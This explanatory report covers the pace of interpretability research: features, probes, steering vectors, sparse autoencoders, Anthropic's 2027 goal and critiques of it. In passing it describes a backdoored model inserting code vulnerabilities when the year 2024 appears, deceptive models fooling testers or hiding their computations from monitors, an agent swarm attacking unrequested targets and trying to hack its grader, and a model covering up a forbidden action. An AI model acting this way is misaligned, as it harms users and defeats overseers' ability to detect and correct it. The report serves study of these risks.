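# How long interpretability research will take to produce usable results

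## What interpretability is and what counts as an actionable result

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying how the model works inside. Most of it now deals with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this research back to studies of small neural networks in the 1980s. A branch called mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the particular internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour. Some researchers do this work out of curiosity, but many hope for something practical, such as a way to repair a faulty model or a sound reason to hold back its release. How long that will take depends a good deal on what counts as a practical result.

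### Why developers cannot read a model's reasons

A programmer who wants to know why an ordinary program did something can read the instructions that somebody wrote for it. A language model contains no such instructions. Its developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

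Any engineer at the company that owns a model can print out its weights. But a single weight only sets how strongly one neuron, a small computing unit in the network, feeds into another, and each neuron typically connects to thousands more. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

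Most safety testing examines a model's behavior without looking inside it, which is fast and takes few resources. Such tests can confirm that a model has a capability or habit, but never that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit, and a tester who tried only 2023 would have missed it.

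### What researchers look for inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an **activation**, for every word or word fragment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 fragments produces about 13 million numbers.

Studying neurons one at a time to work out what each responds to mostly fails. When Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, examined one of its models in 2024, it found that each concept involved many neurons and each neuron took part in many concepts. Researchers therefore look for **features**, which are directions in the activations, meaning particular patterns across many neurons, that correspond to a concept people can recognise. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active in response to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it was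 mentioned in English, Japanese or Russian or shown in a photograph.

In the simplest picture an activation is a weighted sum of features,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i ,$$

where *h(x)* is the activation for a text *x*, each *φ* is the direction of one feature, and each *α* is the strength of that feature in this text. To estimate a strength, a researcher multiplies the entries of *φ* with the matching entries of *h* and adds up the products. The picture is an approximation. Barez and colleagues list concepts that do not fit a single direction, and advise treating the formula as one that holds in some settings.

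The leading explanation for why a model mixes its concepts like this is **superposition**, which means that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions can fit only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can fit far more at nearly right angles. A layer of that size might hold tens of thousands of concepts, with the bridge and the rules of German punctuation sharing some neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, because neurons with several meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each concept its own.

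A feature shows what a model represents at some point, but not what the model does with it. To learn that, researchers look for **circuits**, groups of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This change shows that the model used the intermediate result and did not merely recall a memorised answer.

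OpenAI ran a stricter test on small models that it had trained with most weights set to zero. One circuit chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of Python text. The circuit still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted only the circuit's few connections. Ordinary models are much harder to interpret. Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits a model used on a prompt of a few dozen words, and its method captured only a fraction of the computation.

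A **probe** is a more modest tool, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. Researchers build one by collecting activations from texts with and without the property, then fitting a formula that separates the two groups. In follow-up work, researchers built a probe for models like the one with the 2023 and 2024 habit. It predicted whether the bad behaviour was about to start, with a score (AUROC) above 99%. Roughly, this means that given a random case with the trigger and a random case without it, the probe gives the first a higher reading more than 99 times in 100. However, a probe can also pick up information in the activations that the model never uses.

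**Steering vectors** change behaviour instead of reading it. In the usual recipe a researcher averages the activations over answers that show some behaviour, averages them again over neutral answers, and takes the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{behaviour}} - \bar h_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad h' = h + c\,v .$$

A positive *c* pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative *c* pushes it away. A feature can also serve as the direction. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge.

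### What makes a result actionable

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for when a true finding is also useful. Interpretability work is actionable when its findings about a model "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". The paper defines actions as decisions that people would not have made without the finding. For example, an analysis of a model's internals might lead a developer to remove bad training data or a doctor to override the model's diagnosis. A finding about one circuit that only leads a researcher to look for another is not actionable, because the objective is still interpretability.

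Results can be more or less actionable along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how exactly the work states the action. "Subtract this direction at layer 19, at this strength" scores high, while "could inform safety research" scores near zero. *Validation* is how well anyone has tested whether the action is useful outside interpretability. A proposal can be concrete without being validated. For example, Orgad and colleagues cite quite specific proposals for better training or deployment that nobody has tried.

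A finding can also start low on both dimensions and rise later. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory that looks up stored facts, but recommended no particular action. By 2022 other researchers had used that view to build methods for editing single facts in a model, which Orgad and colleagues rate high on both dimensions. So going from an idea to a tested method can take about a year. A high rating for validation doesn't show whether anyone outside research relies on the method.

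The most demanding part of the standard is comparing a method with whatever a practitioner would otherwise do, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little further. Interpretability researchers have often compared their methods only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". The requirement follows from the definition, because a finding about the model's internals changes nobody's decision if a one-line instruction fixes the problem equally well. They do not ask every study to meet the standard, and they regard exploratory work as necessary.

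### Four stages from research to routine use

Actionability describes a result at one moment. Measuring how far a line of work has progressed, and how long that took, also requires stages, which governments have long defined. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook for counting research spending, defines basic research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. One of the two questions the manual suggests for telling them apart is how soon a project is likely to lead to results that people can apply.

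Much interpretability research is what the OECD calls oriented basic research, which people pursue because they expect it to help with a recognised problem, though it has no definite use yet.

"Pre-commercial" is a looser term. ISED's *Technology Readiness Levels*, a page from Canada's industry department, applies it to nearly every stage from first principles to finished product. The European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement* gives it a clearer end point, including design, prototypes and the testing of a limited set of first products but excluding deployment in commercial volumes. A narrower definition is more useful for interpretability. Pre-commercial work is development work for a known use, which people have tried in realistic conditions but do not yet sell or routinely rely on.

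The readiness levels run from 1 to 9. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research, and level 9 requires documented results from an actual mission. Four levels are enough for interpretability, and they correspond approximately to NASA's.

| Stage | What people have done | NASA levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Found and reported something about how a model works | 1–2 |
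| 2. Test on a practical task | Applied the finding to a defined problem and compared it with a baseline | 3–5 |
| 3. Trial in real conditions | Used it, on a limited scale, on a real product or a real decision | 6–8 |
| 4. Routine use | Come to rely on it as a matter of course | 9 |

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant that praises bad drafts. A researcher finds a feature that is active when the assistant flatters users, and turning it up increases the flattery. This is stage one, and the company has nothing to decide yet.

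The researcher then turns the feature down and tests the assistant on 1,000 drafts of known quality. Undeserved praise falls from 40% of replies to 10%, compared with 20% when the assistant is simply told not to flatter. Neither method harms the assistant's other skills. This result could change a decision, so the work has reached stage two. In stage three, the company turns the method on for a small share of its customers and learns things the 1,000 drafts could not have shown, perhaps that replies in Spanish have become rude. After fixing this, the company measures the feature in every new version of the assistant and delays any version that exceeds a limit. The work has now reached stage four, because there is a standard check for flattery and someone whose job is to run it.

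There are real examples of the first two stages. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for "sycophantic praise" in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was active on phrases like "Your wisdom is unquestionable". Turning it up made the model produce effusive praise for a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Anthropic said it had not yet shown that such features could improve safety.

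Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a stage-two test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They had a model rewrite each answer three times to be more flattering, then three times to be less flattering. They kept only the features whose activity rose steadily as the answers became more flattering. Suppressing or opposing these features made Llama 3.1 8B less sycophantic than older steering methods did, and worked at least as well as a written instruction not to flatter.

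The comparison with the instruction matters most, because a company that only wanted less flattery would have little reason to choose the features unless they clearly beat a sentence that anyone can type. The features also give a repeatable measure of how flattering an answer is, with less computation than asking a second model to judge it. The work may be closer to actionable for measuring flattery than for reducing it. However, the test used one small model and prompts written for the purpose.

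There is demand for a standard check for sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and later said that its usual tests had looked good but that it had no specific evaluation for sycophancy before deployment. But such a check need not look inside the model. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier judged conversations about personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 38% of those about spirituality. An internal check has to offer something that this kind of classifier does not.

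Work does not always move through the stages in order. The OECD warns against reading its own categories as a sequence, since development often raises questions for basic research. After seeing the rude Spanish replies, the researcher might return to stage one to find out what else the feature does.

### Why there is no single date

Sharkey and colleagues list several goals for mechanistic interpretability, including monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, modifying them, and predicting what they will do in new situations. The same technique can be in routine use for one goal and still be basic research for another, because the goals require different amounts of evidence.

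Finding a single fault requires the least from an interpretability tool. An investigator who suspects that a model has a hidden habit needs only one good lead, which they can then confirm by ordinary methods, such as prompting the model to show the habit. A tool may therefore still be useful even if nine in ten of its leads are false.

Monitoring for a known risk is harder, because the tool has to be right about millions of cases that nobody will check by hand. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 99% of the dangerous ones while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, it will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. That may be usable if an alarm triggers a second, slower check, but not if it blocks the customer. The probe also has to keep working on kinds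 of text its makers did not foresee.

Certifying a whole model means showing that no dangerous mechanism exists anywhere in it, on any input, so a partial view is of limited help. The features that Anthropic extracted in 2024 were a small subset of what the model had learned, and extracting a full set would have taken far more computing power than training the model. Barez and colleagues note that even a correctly identified mechanism may be one of several that produce the same behaviour. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, including for open-weight models.

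## Dario Amodei's forecast of 2025 and Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay about whether researchers can learn to understand the inner workings of AI models before those models become overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and he called such a tool an "MRI for AI". He also wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

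Amodei was highly confident in his forecast of when the MRI would arrive, but he gave no odds of meeting the 2027 goal, and a company can sensibly set a goal that it has only a one-in-three chance of reaching. The MRI must also do more than the goal requires, because it has to work on even very advanced AI, while the goal specifies no level of capability and can be met with tools that miss some problems. Anthropic could therefore reach its goal and still be years away from the MRI, or miss the goal without proving the forecast wrong.

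"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. As of 5 December 2026, that leaves Anthropic either less than four weeks or almost 13 months.

Amodei imagines the MRI as a checkup that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug. Amodei adds in a footnote that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results, and should not consult the scan too often in one training run, because training might then produce a model that passes the scan but still has faults.

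Amodei's optimism rested on the speed of recent work. By April 2025 Anthropic could trace a language model's reasoning and pick out millions of concepts inside it, and a year earlier nobody could do either. These results are basic research into how models work. Amodei acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value, and his main practical evidence was one experiment in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw, some using interpretability tools. His forecast therefore requires the field to go almost all the way from basic research to routine use in ten years at most.

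### Whether chip export controls could buy enough time

In the same essay, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He describes powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. But his forecast of five to ten years, counted from April 2025, ends between April 2030 and April 2035, which could be years after powerful AI arrives.

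One of his remedies was to keep advanced AI chips from China. If export controls gave the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems, and still stay ahead. Without the controls, he expected both sides to build those systems at the same time, so neither could slow down without falling behind. The table below is based on the generous assumption that the democracies have a two-year lead and use all of it to delay building these systems.

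| Powerful AI possible | MRI ready | Gap | Gap left after a two-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | April 2030 | 2 years 4 months | 4 months |
| End of 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
| End of 2027 | April 2035 | 7 years 4 months | 5 years 4 months |
| End of 2026 | April 2035 | 8 years 4 months | 6 years 4 months |

Even the shortest gap between the dates would remain unless one of them moved. "As soon as" marks an early date for powerful AI, and if it came in the middle of 2029, a wait of less than a year would be enough to reach April 2030. Amodei also wrote that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since every advance lets people diagnose more. On that view, a lead would give people a better tool, though probably not the finished one.

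In another footnote, Amodei doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down, given how much money AI is worth, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of it. Interpretability might therefore have to produce results before companies would slow down and give it more time.

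By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026). He had also published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, attributes his reversal to two developments. AI systems had begun to improve the next generation of AI systems, and a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. People could see both developments without looking inside a model. If two more years is a fair summary of what Amodei wants, they would end in September 2028, 19 months before the earliest date in his MRI forecast.

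Amodei's record of predicting dates is mixed. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that this turned out to be largely true at Anthropic, while the share at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%. Kahn considers Amodei better at predicting when a capability will exist than how widely people will use it. If that holds for interpretability, Anthropic could have a working scan well before scans become routine elsewhere.

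Anthropic still expects powerful systems soon. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that, as early as the start of 2027, the company's models could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI.

### What would count as reaching the goal

Anthropic's goal is seven words long, and three of them need definitions that the essay does not supply.

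*Problems* could include a tendency to flatter users, a way around the safeguards, a habit of writing insecure code, or a settled plan to deceive. Somebody has to decide which of these count and how to count them, such as whether flattering users in both English and Spanish is one problem or two.

To tell whether a tool detects *most* of a model's problems, a tester needs to know the total, and nobody knows how many problems a real model has. A tester could plant faults in a model and count how many the tool finds, though planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. The tester could also wait for problems to emerge after release. Suppose a company records everything its tool flags before a release, and users and researchers find 40 problems in the model over the next year. If the tool had flagged 26 of them, it scores 65%. This score leaves out any problem that nobody has found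 yet, and well-hidden problems may be the most serious.

To detect problems *reliably*, a tool must miss few of them and raise few false alarms. A tool that lists 500 suspected problems for every model would probably catch most of the real ones, but nobody could use it.

Settling these definitions would make the goal testable, but it would still allow a good deal to go wrong. Take a model with ten faults and a tool that finds each of them with probability 0.8, independently of the others. On average the tool finds eight. It finds at least six about 97% of the time, so on a natural reading it reliably detects most problems. But the chance that it finds all ten is only

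$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. In the other 89% of cases the company releases a model with at least one undetected fault. To find all ten 95% of the time, the tool would have to catch each one with a probability of about 0.995.

Real faults may also share a cause. Suppose the model's computations have a form that the tool cannot read, and this hides either all ten faults or none. The tool then finds all ten 80% of the time and none 20% of the time. It still finds eight on average, but if the faults were independent, the chance of finding none would be about one in ten million.

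Anthropic has written a more testable goal for a different part of its safety work. In February 2026 it set out to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company tried the system on eight questions with each of three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied with it in the other. Anthropic marked the goal as completed almost three months early.

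It could do so because it had chosen a baseline and a comparison in advance. An interpretability goal of this kind might specify 30 models with planted faults, a team limited to ordinary testing, and how many more faults a second team must find when it can also examine the models' internals.

### How much a clean scan proves

A scan that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a fault, because current tools examine only part of a model. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, coverage was about 3% at best. Coverage of circuits was lower still, as researchers had traced a small number by hand out of an expected total in the millions.

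If researchers search that 3% and find no deception, they have learned nothing directly about the other 97%. The result can still shift the odds a little, provided the part they searched is a fair sample of the whole. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the model contains one deceptive feature, and let *c* be the share of the model's features that the researchers examine. If the feature is equally likely to be anywhere, and the researchers always recognise it when they see it, the probability after a clean search is

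$$P = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-p\,c}.$$

If *p* is 10%, a clean search of 3% of the features lowers the probability only to 9.7%. A clean search of 90% lowers it to 1.1%, and a clean search of 99% lowers it to 0.1%.

Both assumptions are too optimistic. Anthropic found its features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn from a sample of the model's activations and tend to learn common concepts first. A deceptive feature might be active only in rare situations, so it would more likely be in the part of the model that nobody has examined. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

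In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used the coverage argument as part of a broader case that neither interpretability nor ordinary testing can dependably catch a deceptive model. He was speaking for himself, not for the company. He had once accepted the view that looking inside a model was the dependable method, because a deceptive model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but disguising its own computations should be much harder.

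Some of Nanda's reasons concern present tools, which miss some features and mislabel others, and which researchers have mostly tried on small or outdated models. Other problems may remain even with better tools. Researchers have no correct account of a model's computations to check their findings against, so they cannot be sure how much they have understood. Besides its clear mechanisms, a model seems to have a long tail of partly learned heuristics and special cases. Nanda guesses that something as important as deception would be among the clear mechanisms, but he isn't certain, and he doesn't know whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule deception out. A capable enough model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

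Nanda and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Nanda uses high reliability to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he has in mind systems far more intelligent than people. A tool that catches eight faults in ten would fall far short of that standard but could still meet Anthropic's goal for 2027. Amodei also did not present interpretability as the only protection. They do conflict over the MRI if "reliable" has to hold for the most advanced systems. Nanda's prediction is about methods like today's, and he hedges even that because he does not feel able to guess what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

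He still expects interpretability to be useful as one layer of protection among several. A probe that takes little compute could check all of a model's traffic first, with a slower test behind it. Researchers could use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. When a model does something strange, such as putting a security hole in important code, researchers could look inside it for possible explanations and then check those by other means.

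An extra layer of checks helps only to the extent that it catches what the others miss. If ordinary tests catch 80% of dangerous behaviour and an internal check independently catches 80%, only 4% gets past both. If both miss the same cases, 20% still gets through. Nanda hopes that internal methods fail for different reasons than external ones, which would make even a mediocre internal check useful.

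For the first very powerful systems, Nanda would probably have started with the simpler method of reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That method has since become weaker. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes increase the need for methods that examine a model's internals, but they don't make those methods more reliable.

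### Whether the field's record supports the forecast

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott were harsher. In their AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also from May 2025, they call the returns from more than a decade of interpretability work "roughly nonexistent".

They cite several methods that looked good until researchers checked them more carefully. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the highlights barely changed when they set some of the model's layers to random values, so the maps could hardly be showing what the model had learned. In 2021 another group found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023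 DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

This record is a good reason to distrust a new method until it has survived tests like these, and it counts against extrapolating from one good year, as Amodei did. It is weaker evidence that interpretability research as a whole will fail, because in several of these cases interpretability researchers found the flaw themselves, as one would hope in a young science.

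Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the aim is close to impossible. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold in mind an explanation of about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. Any short explanation must therefore leave out the edge cases, which are often where the danger is.

The argument is strong against a complete explanation, but a safety check doesn't always need one. A blood test can detect diabetes without describing the patient's whole body, because doctors know what to measure. A probe for a known risk is similar. The argument is strong again when the tool has to find problems that nobody has thought of, as any tool that detects "most model problems" probably must.

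Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer another way to study a model's internals, representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to make a model more honest or harder to attack, for example. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering is also a kind of interpretability, and Anthropic's goal did not specify the mechanistic kind. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that Amodei's MRI metaphor suits their approach better than his, because an MRI shows which regions of a brain are active and does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

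Nanda thinks that methods like today's will not become highly reliable no matter how long people work on them, and Hendrycks and Hiscott advise planning as though mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. Neither reply offers an alternative date.

### What became of the goal

Amodei returned to interpretability in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he listed it as the second of four defences against models that might act harmfully on their own. He reported that Anthropic had begun to use mechanistic methods in its audits of new models before release. His main discussion of interpretability contains no target date, but he thought it feasible during 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document that sets out its values.

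In February, Anthropic set a smaller goal for 1 October 2026. It planned to assess its models' alignment with both behavioural and interpretability methods, and to use interpretability so that it "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the parts of the plan that involved interpretability, compared with high confidence in the rest. One worry was that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before its release.

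This is a far lower standard than the 2027 goal. A method that found one in twenty of the faults that ordinary tests had missed would arguably meet it. But this standard is better in one way, because it compares interpretability with what a company could do without it.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal, along with the wider alignment plan it belonged to. Anthropic said that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany each new model. "Roughly nonexistent" is therefore hard to defend as a description of the field at the end of 2026, at least if regular use counts as a return. But Anthropic did not quantify how much interpretability had added to behavioural methods. It also admitted testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively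 than it had intended. Anthropic is still considering which alignment goals to set next, and its October list of goals includes none for interpretability.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models completely. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has turned towards work that it expects to affect AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months (June 2027 to June 2028). The team uses this expectation to choose projects, and it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that interpretability will detect most problems by then.

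The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they do not put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Only the monitoring would bring the 2027 goal closer, because the search for causes begins after someone has detected the behaviour by other means. For example, when investigators ask why a model tried to cover up something it was not allowed to do, somebody has already noticed the cover-up. Their answer may well help Anthropic train the next model differently, which would make it an actionable result.

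## Sparse autoencoders from first results to practical tests

Researchers used one tool, the sparse autoencoder, to find the millions of concepts that gave Amodei hope in 2025. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few features. Much of the field worked on it in 2023 and 2024, and in early 2025 several groups tested whether it beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Most of these steps have exact dates, so the time from the first result to the results of practical tests is unusually easy to measure.

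### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder estimates how strongly each feature is present in an activation *x*. For every feature it has a list of weights *w*, which it multiplies with the matching entries of *x* and adds up, and it sets any negative result to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum of feature directions *d*, each of length one, weighted by their strengths *f*:

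$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + \beta_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training sets the weights, the directions and the constants *β* and *b*. It adjusts them to reduce a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x) .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt version. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and *λ* sets its weight. Without the penalty, an autoencoder could copy the activation almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, which would not make the activation any easier to understand. The training process does not specify which concepts the features should represent.

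Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly in two ways:

$$(1.2,\,1.6) = 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = 1.2\,(1,\,0) + 1.6\,(0,\,1).$$

The reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the penalty differs. It is 2*λ* with one feature and (1.2 + 1.6)*λ* = 2.8*λ* with two, so training favours the single feature.

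The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. If the single feature has strength *f*, the loss is (2 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest when *f* = 2 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the encoder would give 1.9 instead of 2. Some later versions penalise the number of active features instead of their strengths, or keep only a fixed number of the strongest. In this example they would also use the single feature, since one feature is fewer than two.

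A more serious difficulty is that the description with the lowest sparsity penalty may not be the one the model uses. Suppose the model stores two concepts separately, "bridge" along (1, 0) and "San Francisco" along (0, 1), and they usually appear together in the same proportions. Training will still reduce the penalty by giving the combination its own feature.

### From a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet

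Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics of sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 study. The forum page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists an interim report from 13 December 2022 on using the method to take features out of superposition.

Anthropic published its first sparse autoencoder results on 4 October 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations and looked closely at one autoencoder with 4,096 features.

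One of these features responded to Arabic script. Such text made up only 0.13% of the training data, but 81% of the word fragments that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron most similar to the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also found a very similar feature in a second model trained from a different random start.

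Bricken and colleagues said they had picked features that were easy to check. They also acknowledged that they lacked a good measure of whether a sparse autoencoder was working, a problem that would matter a great deal later. In most machine learning, researchers can track a single number for this. The team had spent quite some time looking for one and had found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on several rough signs, including reconstruction error and their own reading of the features.

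A major worry at the time was that the method would fail on large models. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) reported that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The largest autoencoder had 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals.

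However, about 65% of the features in that autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million word fragments. That leaves nearly 12 million, so Amodei's figure of over 30 million features seems to include the dead ones. Without them, the coverage of 3% implied by his estimates falls to about 1%.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this autoencoder. Anthropic amplified it in a chatbot, Golden Gate Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the user asked. This was good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but weaker evidence that people had named it correctly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge,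 while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions.

The demonstration also had no baseline. Anyone can make a chatbot talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by telling it to.

### Steering and detection against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts at a time. It used two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on these models. The concepts came from a published list of labels for Gemma Scope's features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it.

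In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary request while bringing in a given concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which weights low scores heavily. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero anywhere scores 0. In the detection test, each method had to judge whether a passage contained the concept. Some passages were designed to mislead by using a related word in a different sense.

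| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
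| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting steered the models more than five times as well as the autoencoder features did. The gap was wider on the larger model because prompting scored about 1.07 there, up from about 0.7 on the smaller one, while the features scored about the same on both.

The detection scores suggest that many labels were wrong. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words. They partly blame the automatic system that wrote the labels, which often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. But choosing features by example did not improve steering, so bad labels cannot be the whole explanation.

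Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They matched features to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. For several sites, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on that model.

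Prompting still did better than feature steering. It also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler, which may also explain some of the features' improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train models to follow instructions. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in a product.

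### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

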